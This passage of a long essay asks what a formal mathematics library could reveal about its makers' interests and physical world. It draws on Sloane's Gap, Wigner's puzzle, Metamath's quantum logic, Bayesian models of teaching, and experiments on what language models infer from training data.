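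Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist, suggested plotting how often each number appears in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The points formed a downward-sloping cloud with a pale stripe through it, which seemed to divide numbers into popular and unpopular ones. Gauvrit, Delahaye and Zenil (2011) named the stripe after the encyclopedia's founder and tried to explain it in *Sloane's Gap*.

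They first fitted a curve to the numbers up to 10,000. If N(n) is the number of times that n appears, then roughly

$$N(n) \approx \frac{2.57 \times 10^6}{n^{1.33}}.$$

(Their paper prints the constant as 2.57 × 10⁸, but the regression it comes from gives 10⁶.) For numbers near 1,729 the curve predicts about 127 appearances. In February 2009 the actual counts were:

| Number | Appearances | A property |
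|---|---|---|
| 1,728 | 622 | 12 × 12 × 12 |
| 1,729 | 380 | The smallest sum of two positive cubes in two different ways |
| 1,730 | 106 | 2 × 5 × 173 |

Algorithmic complexity can explain the falling curve. The complexity K(n) of a number n is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print 16,384 because it is 2¹⁴, but 47,934 has no obvious short program. The chance that a random program prints n is about 2 to the power −K(n). Most numbers need a program of at least log₂ n digits, which puts that chance between 1/n and 1/(n(log₂ n)²), up to a constant factor. Near n = 1,000, the second expression falls like n to the power −1.29, which is close to the measured curve. A catalogue of random descriptions would therefore look roughly like the encyclopedia, though the 180-digit limit also makes large numbers rarer.

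The theory doesn't predict a stripe. To study it, Gauvrit and colleagues drew a line through the gap and examined the numbers from 301 to 10,000 that lay above it. For most of the range, they placed the line so that 18% of nearby numbers would be above it. The overall figure of 18.2% therefore largely reflects that choice, and the important result is which numbers lie above the line.

| Kind of number | How many | Share above the gap |
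|---|---|---|
| Primes | 1,167 | 99.7% |
| Squares | 83 | 95.2% |
| Unusually many prime factors | 811 | 39% |
| All numbers from 301 to 10,000 | 9,700 | 18.2% |

Gauvrit and colleagues argued that complexity alone should produce a continuous cloud, because n + 1 is never much more complex than n. They also ran a simulation that built random formulas by adding, subtracting and multiplying by small constants, and sometimes squaring, then recorded the first 20 values of each formula. The eight million values formed a falling cloud with no gap. The team concluded that the gap has a social cause, and suggested that mathematicians submit more sequences containing certain fairly simple numbers because those numbers especially interest them.

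### Is the gap really social?

The argument from complexity is weak for numbers this small, because the theory fixes K(n) only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. The number 1,729 appears 3.6 times as often as 1,730. A difference in complexity of less than two bits would account for that, and no theorem about algorithmic complexity rules out a difference of that size.

A more basic problem is that the simulation's formulas contain no division and no way to test whether one number divides another, so they can't define the primes. A catalogue built from these formulas will have no band of primes, whatever its makers are interested in.

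Suppose instead that one in five entries in a catalogue of numbers up to 10,000 comes from sequences made up only of primes, while the rest are spread evenly over all the numbers. There are 1,229 primes in that range, so the prime entries fall on only about an eighth of the numbers. Compared with other numbers, a prime would appear

$$1 + \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}229} \approx 3$$

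times as often. A number is either prime or not, so nothing would lie in between, and there would be a gap. What remains to explain is why so many sequences involve primes. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, so any makers who studied multiplication would have reasons to keep returning to them. Squares and numbers with many factors also have special roles in multiplication.

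Gauvrit and colleagues accept that the extra interest may have mathematical as well as cultural reasons. One of their examples shows why the two are hard to separate. Numbers of the form 2ⁿ + 1 are above the gap, though they are hardly simpler than numbers of the form 2ⁿ + 2. But 2ⁿ + 1 can be prime, as 17 and 257 are, whereas 2ⁿ + 2 is never prime when n is at least 1, because it is even and greater than 2. Scientific American reports that only the first kind is above the gap. That is no longer quite true, since a later count includes 8,194, which is 2¹³ + 2, among the popular numbers.

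The nearest thing to a replication is *Popular Numbers, Part 1*, in which the blogger lipschultz used 296,522 sequences and counted how many contain each number, instead of adding up every appearance. The curve was nearly the same, with an exponent of −1.29, and 98% of primes were above the line. The gap was fainter, though it was clearer in two YouTube channels about mathematics. These channels have far fewer videos than the encyclopedia has sequences, and one person recorded all the numbers in them. All 20 numbers up to 10,000 that have more divisors than any smaller number were also popular. Because lipschultz used a larger version of the same encyclopedia, the count confirms the pattern but not the explanation.

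The later count does show a clear human influence. The numbers 1111, 2222 and so on up to 9999 are all popular. The equivalent numbers in base eight run from 585 (written 1111) to 4,095 (written 7777), and only three of these seven are popular. One of the three is 4,095, which may be popular because it equals 2¹² − 1. Nothing about multiplication favours 2222 over 1,170, its equivalent in base eight, so the difference almost certainly comes from the way people write numbers. Other cases are unclear. For example, the multiples of 1001 up to 9009 are all popular, but this could be because they read the same backwards in base ten or because each is a product of 7, 11, 13 and a single digit.

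Most of the numbers above the gap are therefore there for good mathematical reasons, and a much smaller set is there because the people who find them interesting count in base ten. Gauvrit and colleagues showed that the gap exists and identified the numbers that cause it, but they did not show that social factors produced it.

### Agreement among people who learned the same mathematics

Gauvrit and colleagues suggest that the encyclopedia could count as an objective view of numbers, or at least a widely shared one, because it combines the independent views of many contributors. But those views are not independent, because the contributors learned about primes at school and many found the encyclopedia because they already liked the sort of sequence it contains.

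Suppose ten communities all choose the same one of two options. If mathematics forces the choice, they are almost certain to agree. If the choice is contingent but all ten inherited it from the same teachers, they are again almost certain to agree. Only if it is contingent and they chose independently is agreement surprising. The other nine would each have to match the first by luck, which has a probability of

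$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^9 = \tfrac{1}{512}.$$

Agreement is therefore strong evidence against independent, arbitrary choices, but it does not change the relative odds of a forced choice and a shared culture. Adding an eleventh community with the same teachers would not change those odds either.

Gangloff recognizes this, and describes agreement within one culture as evidence only that people share a judgement. Gangloff proposes to keep extending the comparison to other libraries, other fields and later years, but all of the people included would still be doing modern mathematics. Adding language models doesn't broaden the comparison much. The ratings from Gangloff's model judge and from a larger model made by another company had a correlation of 0.895, which is unsurprising because both had learned from human writing.

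Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because when people with the same education make different choices, mathematics can't have determined them all. The small, stable differences between authors are therefore better evidence that some choices could have gone otherwise than the 91–99% agreement is that others had to be made as they were.

Going further would require theorems from makers that had not learned from people. One possible source is the system that Ota and colleagues built from three axioms of logic. Researchers could rank its theorems using Gangloff's weights and check whether the 38 it kept as lemmas came out on top. But people wrote the rule for keeping lemmas, and it favours theorems that are hard to prove again, so a preference for long proofs would be partly built in.

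## What the selection suggests about the physical world

The mathematicians in all these comparisons share a physical world as well as an education, and their shared world could also explain some of their agreement. If people take mathematical ideas from the space they live in and the way things move, a library that contains no physics might still reveal something about space and motion.

Some physical facts are more likely than others to show in the selection. The physicist Eugene Wigner distinguished laws of nature from initial conditions in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960). It is a law that heavy objects fall at the same rate whatever their shape. The existence of the Earth is an initial condition, which no law explains. People have built whole branches of mathematics around laws, but an initial condition seldom contributes more than a number.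 An example is the 365 in the birthday problem, which is about how many days the Earth takes to go round the Sun.

### Wigner's puzzle and the historians' reply

Wigner accepted that elementary geometry came from the actual world, but thought most advanced concepts did not. Mathematicians had developed complex numbers, for example, because they led to beautiful theorems, and nothing in ordinary experience suggests a square root of −1. Yet physicists kept needing such concepts. Wigner compared the physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens every door on the first or second try.

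The fit was also much closer than anyone had reason to expect. Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4%, but it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Werner Heisenberg worked out rules for quantum mechanics that made sense only for simple cases such as hydrogen. Max Born noticed that they were the rules for multiplying matrices, which mathematicians had long known. Physicists then applied matrices to helium, where Heisenberg's original rules were meaningless, and the calculated lowest energy matched the measured value to one part in ten million.

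Wigner rejected an explanation that would have appealed to Minsky, which is that mathematics uses the simplest concepts and these were bound to appear in any description of nature. Wigner thought that mathematicians choose concepts for the clever arguments they allow, and that complex numbers are far from simple.

In *The Physical Origin of Physically Useful Mathematics* (2011), the historian of mathematics Jesper Lützen attributes the puzzle of why mathematics fits the physical world so well to a dogmatic belief that people develop higher mathematics only for its formal beauty. He argues that physics influenced mathematics from antiquity to the 20th century, which makes the fit far more reasonable. In *En videnskabelig duo*, Lützen draws his examples from his own research, including the work of Joseph Liouville and the early history of distributions, a generalization of functions. Ivor Grattan-Guinness,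 another historian of mathematics, made a similar argument in 2008, adding that scientists build new theories by analogy with old ones and so carry the same mathematics from one subject to the next. On this account, the fit is partly a selection effect, because people developed much of the mathematics for similar physical problems.

Even the standard example of mathematics that found a use only later had some connection to physics from the start. Bhattacharya (2024), in *Why physics is unreasonably good at creating new math*, recalls Einstein's delight in 1915 that purely mathematical work more than half a century old described gravity. Much of that work was Bernhard Riemann's. More than a third of Riemann's publications were in physics, and his 1854 lecture introducing his geometry ended by asking what determines distances in real space.

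If Wigner was right, mathematicians chose their advanced concepts without regard to physics and would have chosen the same ones under other physical laws, so the selection passes the alternate-universe test for those laws. A learner that knew of Wigner's miracle could guess that physics uses beautiful mathematics, but it would make the same guess in the octopuses' universe. If Lützen was right, the choices depended partly on physics, and a library could reveal more about physics if history can explain more of the miracle.

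### Geometry in three dimensions

The most obvious physical fact to look for is that space has three dimensions, but counting theorems is a poor way to find it. By Wolfram's count, Euclid's *Elements* has 173 theorems on plane geometry and only 75 on solid geometry, so a learner might conclude that the makers lived in two dimensions.

A better clue is that Euclid stopped at three. His last book constructs the five regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces and corners are all alike. The same question makes sense in any number of dimensions:

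| Dimensions | Convex regular shapes |
|---|---|
| 2 | Infinitely many (the regular polygons) |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 or more | 3 in each |

Ludwig Schläfli found the six regular convex four-dimensional shapes around 1850, and one of them has no counterpart in any other dimension. On mathematical grounds, four dimensions deserved at least as much attention as three. Euclid's omission of them is therefore decent evidence that his readers lived in three dimensions, or at least perceived three. These possibilities are hard to separate because geometry may depend on the senses as well as on space. *Why the effectiveness of mathematics in the natural sciences is not surprising* (Suppes, 2011) discusses the space of touch, which people and many other animals use, and which researchers have often studied with blind participants.

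The clue is weaker in a modern library. Mathlib states most of its Euclidean geometry for any number of dimensions. It does single out three dimensions for the cross product, which takes two arrows and gives a third at right angles to both. Physicists use the cross product for magnetism and rotation, but it is also mathematically unusual, because a product of this kind exists only in three dimensions and in seven. Makers from a space with some other number of dimensions would have reason to define both, so a library with only the three-dimensional product would be a hint that its makers lived in three dimensions.

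### Differential equations

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. An emphasis on such equations might reveal that things in the makers' world move smoothly and obey laws about acceleration. Wigner points out that this did not have to be so. A planet's acceleration, the second derivative of its position, has a simple expression, but its position and velocity do not.

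The history supports this reading. According to Lützen, Charles Sturm and Joseph Liouville created a whole new subject in articles of 1836–37 about the equation

$$(kV')' + (gr - l)V = 0,$$

where k, g and l are given functions, r is a number, and V has to meet a condition at each end of an interval. In the simplest case this is V″ = −rV, with V equal to 0 at both 0 and π. The solutions are sin x, sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, and r can only be 1, 4, 9 and so on. They describe the notes of a string with fixed ends. *Sturm-Liouville Eigenvalue Problems* lists a second use, the energy levels of a quantum oscillator, which nobody could have had in mind in 1836.

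But mathematicians with no interest in strings could have arrived at the same equation, because the equations that describe acceleration are also the first ones that are difficult to solve. There is a general formula for solving a linear equation for V that contains only the first derivative, but usually not for one that contains the second.

The same coincidence affects the clearest example, the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations are

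$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure and ν measures how sticky the fluid is. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side gives the effects of friction and pressure. The second equation keeps the volume of each piece constant. The prize question that OpenAI's agents settled was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. Because the question specifies three dimensions, it looks like a direct record of the space its authors lived in.

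There is, however, a mathematical reason to ask about three. Any solution has smaller, faster copies: if u(x, t) solves the equations, so does λu(λx, λ²t) for any positive λ. In d dimensions the copy's energy is the original's multiplied by

$$\lambda^2\cdot\lambda^{-d} = \lambda^{2-d}.$$

A half-size copy of a flow (λ = 2) has the same energy as the original in two dimensions, half in three, and a quarter in four. Friction can only reduce the total energy. In two dimensions this helps keep a flow from concentrating into ever smaller and faster whirls, and by 1960 mathematicians had proved that smooth flows there stay smooth. In three dimensions smaller whirls have less energy, so the same argument fails. Three is the lowest dimension in which the problem is hard, so four-dimensional makers might also have asked about it. But they would presumably have asked about four as well, so the omission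 of four dimensions from the prize question is a small clue that the makers live in three.

The equations reveal even less about what fluids are made of. They follow from conservation of mass and momentum and a simple rule for friction. In the 1980s physicists obtained nearly the same equations, for flow in a plane, from imaginary particles that hop around a hexagonal grid. The octopuses have different atoms, but their water might flow much like ours, and they could have posed the same problem.

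### Hilbert spaces

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system is a vector in a Hilbert space that uses complex numbers. A learner that found a great deal about such spaces might infer that its makers' world was a quantum one, though there are three other reasons to study them. Two were discussed earlier: Hilbert spaces resemble the space we see, and right angles between functions are useful. *Sturm-Liouville Eigenvalue Problems* gives the third. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which is useful all over mathematics, and Hilbert spaces are the natural setting for extending this fact to infinitely many dimensions.

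The history is mixed. David Hilbert developed his theory in the first decade of the 20th century from equations that had come partly from physics. He used the word "spectrum" for a set of eigenvalues years before anyone knew that the spectra of atoms were examples, which fits Wigner's account. But John von Neumann gave the modern abstract definition in the late 1920s, while working on the mathematical foundations of quantum mechanics. Complex numbers are no clearer as evidence. Wigner calls them close to a necessity in quantum mechanics, but mathematicians had used them since the 16th century to solve cubic equations. A general treatment of Hilbert spaces would therefore be weak evidence of quantum physics, and something more specialized would tell a learner more.

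### Norman Megill's quantum logic

Metamath contains such a thing because of the interests of its creator, Norman Megill, who studied electrical engineering at MIT and co-founded a consulting firm. The curriculum vitae in his doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Modelling of Quantum Mechanical Equations in the Finite- and Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (Megill, 2011), describes the foundations of mathematics and quantum physics as originally a side interest. That interest led to about two dozen papers and a long collaboration with the physicist Mladen Pavičić, who supervised the thesis at the University of Zagreb. In a notice of Megill's death, *Norman Megill (1950-2021)*, Carneiro (2021) confirms that Megill used Metamath to formalize this work.

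Quantum logic applies "and", "or" and "not" to parts of a Hilbert space. "And" gives whatever two parts have in common, "or" gives the smallest flat part that contains both, and "not" gives everything at right angles to a part. For example, let a, b and c be three different lines through one point in a plane. Then "b or c" is the whole plane, so "a and (b or c)" is a. But a meets b and c only at the point, so "(a and b) or (a and c)" is just the point. The two results would be equal under the distributive law, which holds in ordinary logic but fails here.

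A weaker rule survives, the orthomodular law. If a lies inside b, then

$$b = a \vee a'b.$$

In the plane, this means that a line and the line perpendicular to it together give back the whole plane. Structures that obey this law and a few simpler ones are called orthomodular lattices. Parts of a Hilbert space also obey stronger laws, and Alan Day found the first of these in 1975. There are infinitely many such laws, and mathematicians have not identified them all.

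Metamath's *Quantum Logic Explorer* holds around 1,000 proofs by Megill, Pavičić and others. *Theorem List (p. 5 of 13)* dates some of Megill's to October 1997, two decades before Mathlib. A separate part of Metamath's main library covers Hilbert space. *Hilbert Space Explorer* gives "a strong physical and philosophical motivation" for studying Hilbert space, and derives the laws of quantum logic from it as a "physical justification" for studying quantum logic too.

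The Hilbert space part has 1,523 entries in Metamath's *Theorem List (p. 318 of 489)*, many with Megill's initials and dates between 1999 and 2006. It stayed that size while the library grew from 45,683 entries in one version to 49,798 in another, and notes on its theorems discourage new uses of them. It makes up nearly 5% of the larger version, excluding the areas where users keep their own work.

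If all the names were removed, a learner would still find about 1,000 proofs in a logic without the distributive law, and it might be able to work back to Hilbert space. Maria Solèr proved in 1995 that, with some extra axioms, a lattice of this kind determines a Hilbert space over the real numbers, the complex numbers or the quaternions, a four-dimensional number system. This logic is the best physical clue of the three because it is hard to think of many reasons other than quantum mechanics for writing so much about it. The lattice could still have come from pure geometry, since Day's law is closely related to a theorem of Girard Desargues, who was trying to help artists and stonecutters in the 17th century.

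Metamath's library includes the Bessel function partly because one of its makers happened to have an unusual hobby. Mathlib is far larger, but it still lacked the function in January 2026. A learner that compared the two libraries might wrongly conclude that Metamath's makers came from a civilization with more advanced physics.

### The parallel postulate

A learner could also reasonably but wrongly conclude that Euclid's fifth postulate holds in physical space. Under the postulate, two lines that cross a third meet on the side where the inner angles add up to less than 180°. Pythagoras's theorem and the rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° both depend on it. Unlike the apotomes, it kept its central place for more than two thousand years, but as Wolfram notes, it is not true of the curved space in our universe.

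The error is tiny on Earth. In Euclid's geometry, a ball with surface area A has radius √(A/4π). According to general relativity, the distance to the centre of a uniform ball of mass M is longer than that by about

$$\frac{GM}{3c^2},$$

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. For the Earth this is 1.5 millimetres out of 6,371 kilometres, and for the Sun it is about half a kilometre. No surveyor in ancient Greece could have noticed.

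A learner that inferred a flat universe from the *Elements* would be wrong about the universe, though nearly right about the part that Euclid's readers could measure. It would have recovered those readers' belief about space. It might not recover even the makers' belief from a modern library, because flat geometry is mathematically interesting whether or not space is flat. It is the only geometry of constant curvature in which a triangle can grow without changing its angles. On a sphere, for example, a larger triangle has a larger angle sum. Scale drawings therefore work only in flat space, and makers who knew that their space was curved would still have good reason to study flat geometry.

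Wigner worried about a similar problem in physics, where theories that physicists consider false can be alarmingly accurate. His main example treats the electrons in a metal as if they moved freely. It explains how an insulator can resist a current 10²⁶ times as strongly as a metal does, yet physicists regard it as a crude approximation. He also mentions Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles on circles that once described the planets, and Bohr's model of the atom, though he thought their successes were narrower. A library full of the geometry of epicycles would show what its makers had once believed about the sky.

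### Libraries of physics

Formal libraries of physics contain explicit laws and constants, so they leave much less to infer about the physical world. PhysLean, a Lean library that grew out of a project by the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith, contains definitions and theorems about subjects such as quantum mechanics and particle physics.

An explicit number may be less informative than it looks. The reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, is about 1.0546 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Since 2019 people have defined the kilogram by fixing this value, so the digits mainly reflect a human choice of units. The ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,836, is the same in any units, so it would be a clue to the makers' physics.

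Nor do all the traces disappear with the names. PhysLean includes conditions that the charges of elementary particles must satisfy if the theory is to be consistent. For one family of particles in the Standard Model, the accepted theory, one condition is

$$6q^3 + 3u^3 + 3d^3 + 2l^3 + e^3 = 0.$$

In suitable units the charges are q = 1, u = −4, d = 2, l = −3 and e = 6, and the terms 6, −192, 24, −54 and 216 add up to 0. The arithmetic is true in every universe. The coefficient 6 is there because one kind of quark comes in three "colours" and two varieties, and the other coefficients count particles in the same way. Without the names, the equation becomes a selection trace, since it is hard to see why anyone who had never heard of quarks would choose those five coefficients.

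Even here a learner would have to be careful. PhysLean also covers theories beyond the Standard Model that no experiment has confirmed, including one with a second Higgs field. Lean checks what follows from a theory, not whether the theory describes the physical world, so a valid proof about the second Higgs field is not evidence that the field exists.

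## Whether a learner with no other knowledge could read the traces

Suppose a learner has seen only a formal library whose names have all been replaced with arbitrary labels. To infer a fact about the library's makers, it must first notice that some kinds of theorem appear more often than they would if nobody had preferred them. It must then describe the preference, for example as "when a theorem mentions digits, the base is usually ten". Finally, it must interpret the preference as a fact about bodies, institutions or physics, such as "the makers have ten fingers".

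People hardly notice that they are inferring ten fingers from base ten, because they already know about fingers. A learner could make the same inference with a single use of Bayes' rule if it knew how often ten-fingered and eight-fingered makers write down rules about base ten, but the library doesn't contain those frequencies.

### How somebody chose the examples

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

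$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The term P(d | h) depends on how the learner thinks the data came about. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, compare three possibilities, using the word "cat" as an example. A room contains 20 objects, including two cats and three dogs. A speaker points at one of the cats and calls it by an unfamiliar word. The learner thinks the word means either "cat" or "animal", and considers the two equally likely beforehand.

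| How the speaker picked the object | Chance of this cat if the word means "cat" | Chance if it means "animal" | Odds for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole room (weak sampling) | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1 to 1 |
| At random from the things the word applies to (strong sampling) | 1/2 | 1/5 | 2.5 to 1 |
| To help the learner (pedagogical sampling) | 1/2 | 2/25 | 6.25 to 1 |

The last row takes a little more work. A helpful teacher of the word "animal" would rather point at a dog, because that rules out "cat". Suppose the teacher picks each object in proportion to how strongly a learner who assumed strong sampling would then believe the right meaning. After a dog, that learner would be certain of "animal". After a cat, the learner would give it a probability of only 2/7. The chance of pointing at this particular cat is therefore

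$$\frac{2/7}{2\times 2/7+3\times 1}=\frac{2}{25}.$$

If the learner takes this into account, and the teacher expects the learner to, the odds rise to nearly 12 to 1 and keep rising with each further round of such reasoning. Shafto and colleagues tested their model in games where people played both roles, and it predicted fairly well what teachers chose and what learners concluded.

A formal library could be any of these kinds of sample. If someone had picked statements at random and kept the true ones, the library would contain no information about anyone's interests. If the makers wrote down what they cared about, every theorem is a small piece of evidence of their interests. A textbook is closer to the helpful teacher, so a missing example is evidence too. Someone who wanted to explain written numbers to a stranger would show several bases, so a book that uses only base ten was probably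 not meant for strangers. Its makers may not even have thought of the base as a choice. The learner isn't told which kind of sample it has, so it has to infer that as well.

### Five problems in base ten

Detecting and describing a preference can take very little data. Suppose the learner finds five problems about the digits of numbers, and all five use base ten. It considers two hypotheses:

- **A:** the makers drew each base evenly from the 15 bases between 2 and 16.
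- **B:** the makers had one favourite base, which could equally well be any of the 15. They used it 90% of the time and otherwise drew evenly.

Under A, the probability that all five problems use base ten is (1/15)⁵, or about 1 in 760,000. Under B, the favourite is ten with probability 1/15, and each problem then uses base ten with probability 0.9 + 0.1/15, or about 0.907. The other possible favourites add almost nothing. So the ratio is

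$$\frac{\tfrac1{15}\times 0.907^5}{\left(\tfrac1{15}\right)^5}\approx 31{,}000.$$

A learner that had given B only one chance in a thousand would now favour it by about 31 to 1. The exact strength of the preference hardly matters, since the likelihood ratio would still be about 2,200 if the preference under B were 50% instead of 90%.

The evidence for the description is even stronger. If B is right, each problem is 136 times as likely when the favourite is ten as when it is any other particular base. After five problems, the odds that the favourite is ten are more than three billion to one.

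None of this is evidence about fingers, because five problems in base eight would have given the same ratio of 31,000. To learn why the makers favoured ten, the learner would have to split B into explanations, such as fingers, an ancient ruler's decree or the design of an early calculating machine. If the makers favour ten and use it 90% of the time under each explanation, then each gives the five problems the same probability, and a million more problems would not change the odds between them. Fingers are also not always the right guess, since the Babylonians wrote numbers in base sixty.

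### The case for a very powerful learner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that a clever enough learner could work out much more than people expect. The story is set in a world where the average person is about as clever as our gifted students. The stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, and stop after 4,194,304 changes. People arrange the changes into a grid of 512 by 256 cells and study it for ten years. Their best theory is that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives, in which the objects have moved slightly, and then a third, from which people can calculate the objects' accelerations. They eventually work out most of the senders' physics, guess how the senders evolved, and outwit them.

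Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a minute part of the available evidence. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it carries no information about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation. The second limit is essentially davidad's alternate-universe test, so Yudkowsky and davidad agree about data that pass it. But Yudkowsky thinks that the limits are far beyond anything people have reached, and that the tiniest correlation is enough for an ideal learner. In the story, even the order in which the stars change could carry information about the senders' world. The same would be true of the order of theorems in a library.

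*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, is the best published reply. Titotal argues that the first few frames of a video rule out many possible worlds, but frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Higher resolution doesn't help either if the relevant information never reaches the camera's sensor.

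More data of the same kind may also fail to separate rival explanations. In Newton's theory, two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with billions of times that force. A webcam would show both apples accelerating downwards but not towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The footage would also fit a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or ground that pulls on things. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and protection from draughts. titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics programs with no law of gravity in the relevant code.

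Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that the learner would be considering general relativity, perhaps not as its main theory, but titotal takes him to mean that the learner would think the theory fairly likely. A learner could well come up with the right hypothesis without having a good reason to believe it.

For a learner with a mathematical library, titotal's objection is the more serious one. The falling apple at least caused the picture, whereas the makers' world determined only which theorems are in the library, not whether they are true. Another thousand problems in base ten would add little, just as frame 2,001 would. A library could also mislead the learner as computer graphics could, since someone may have written it in base eight for a game about eight-fingered aliens.

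Yudkowsky's decoders also have a great advantage over a learner that has seen only mathematics. They already know some physics and have studied evolution, so they know what sort of thing a sender might be.

### Where ideas about the makers would come from

A learner that had seen only mathematics would still have material for building hypotheses. Mathlib includes probability, differential equations and some of the theory of computation, which the learner could in principle use to write down a formal model of creatures that move, remember and count. But it could also write down endlessly many other models, and it would need a reason to take this one seriously.

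Yudkowsky's ideal learner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Specifying which of 15 bases the makers favour takes log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. The theory that the makers have ten fingers and count on them also has to specify the number ten, so it saves no bits there, and it has to describe creatures, hands and a habit of counting on them as well. If that takes 100 more bits, the bare rule "favour ten" starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the finger theory. Both predict the same problems, so seeing more problems doesn't change that ratio.

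An interpretation becomes worthwhile when it connects preferences that look unrelated. Having ten fingers explains little besides the use of base ten. Living in three-dimensional space would explain more, including a cross product defined only for three dimensions, a treatment of regular solids that stops at three dimensions, and a famous question about fluids in three dimensions. But the rule "favour three" would account for most of that list without mentioning space. To improve on that rule, the idea of a physical space would have to predict something else, such as an interest in acceleration or in what happens when solid objects turn.

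This also suggests the best argument on Yudkowsky's side. A single program might explain all the preferences by simulating a whole universe, finding a planet where somebody writes a library, and copying it out. The laws of physics may be short, and singling out one planet among 10²⁴ takes only about 80 bits. A large library has a great many arbitrary features, so this program could be shorter than any direct description of them. An ideal learner would then prefer it, and would learn about fingers and much else from the same simulation.

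The program would also have to specify every accident that the laws leave open, such as which volunteers wrote the library, so it would be longer than it first seems. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction or simulate a universe up to the invention of Lean. A real learner would have to get the idea of makers with less computation. People get it from living among other people, and language models get it from reading.

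### Models that had read human text first

Experiments on language models show how much that reading contributes. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact removed from its training data. They trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on distances and directions between real cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One statement was that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement identified City 50337, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km from it. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them with memorized figures.

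Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without seeing the distances again. Other versions of the experiment used the results of coin flips or the outputs of an unknown function. The models could often give the coin's bias or write down the function, though not reliably.

Several distances are enough to fix a point on a globe, so the data determined the position of City 50337. The model had learned the city's name and facts about French food from earlier training, not from this data, along with the positions of Sydney and the other known cities. Treutlein and colleagues note that their tests require skills and knowledge from that earlier training.

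*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) gave a model background knowledge and observed behaviour separately. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which always replies in German, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The descriptions contained no sample replies. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own replies had all been in German, and asked for its name. It was more likely to answer "Pangolin" than before it saw the conversation. Models that had never read the descriptions could not do this, however many German replies they saw.

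The trained model often missed the right explanation, even with it stored in memory. It did badly on the other two chatbots, and after a conversation full of words beginning with vowels it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than before. A learner that had seen only Lean would be worse off than the untrained models, which at least had a concept of a chatbot.

A model may also change in response to its data without interpreting the data correctly. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy saw about a hundred examples. Terry predicted that the southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, but both changed their answers to political questions in much the same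 way. For instance, the original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 out of 9, while both copies often rated theirs at 0. Someone who tested only the coastal copy might have attributed this change to the politics of the coast. Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a stranger case, called subliminal learning. Researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a second model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the second model sometimes replies enthusiastically about cats, although the data never mentions them. Numbers can therefore carry a trace of their maker that no human reader would notice. But the second model comes to resemble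 the first without necessarily inferring anything about it, and it must already have known what cats are. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so the effect may depend more on the training method than on how much anyone could infer from the numbers.

### Models that started from nothing

The closest comparison to a learner with only a formal library is a model that starts with random parameters and is never trained on human text. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained such models on geography. The data contained only arbitrary codes for 5,075 real cities and the answers to geometric questions about them, with no coordinates. One line, for instance, gave the distance between cities 0865 and 4879 as 769. Other questions concerned angles, areas or whether two line segments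 crossed.

The model that learned all seven kinds of question represented the cities in a pattern that looked like a map of the world. Park saw this map by plotting the directions in which the model's internal states varied most, without using the cities' locations. Models trained on different questions also developed similar internal patterns, provided each had learned at least two kinds. So a learner without any human text can reconstruct a hidden structure from scattered facts, and learners that start from different facts can converge on the same structure.

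The contrast with City 50337 shows what the models lacked. Distances alone would determine the map's shape, but not its position, its orientation or whether it is mirror-reversed, and nothing in the data identifies the dots as cities or indicates that people live in them. Park had included only cities with more than 100,000 people, so the crowded parts of the map are a selection trace of where people settled. The model can pick up the crowding but has no way to find out what the dots represent. Park usually checked for a map by fitting a probe, a simple formula that estimates the true coordinates from the model's internal state. People had to supply those coordinates, and Park warns that this kind of probing "only surfaces what we look for".

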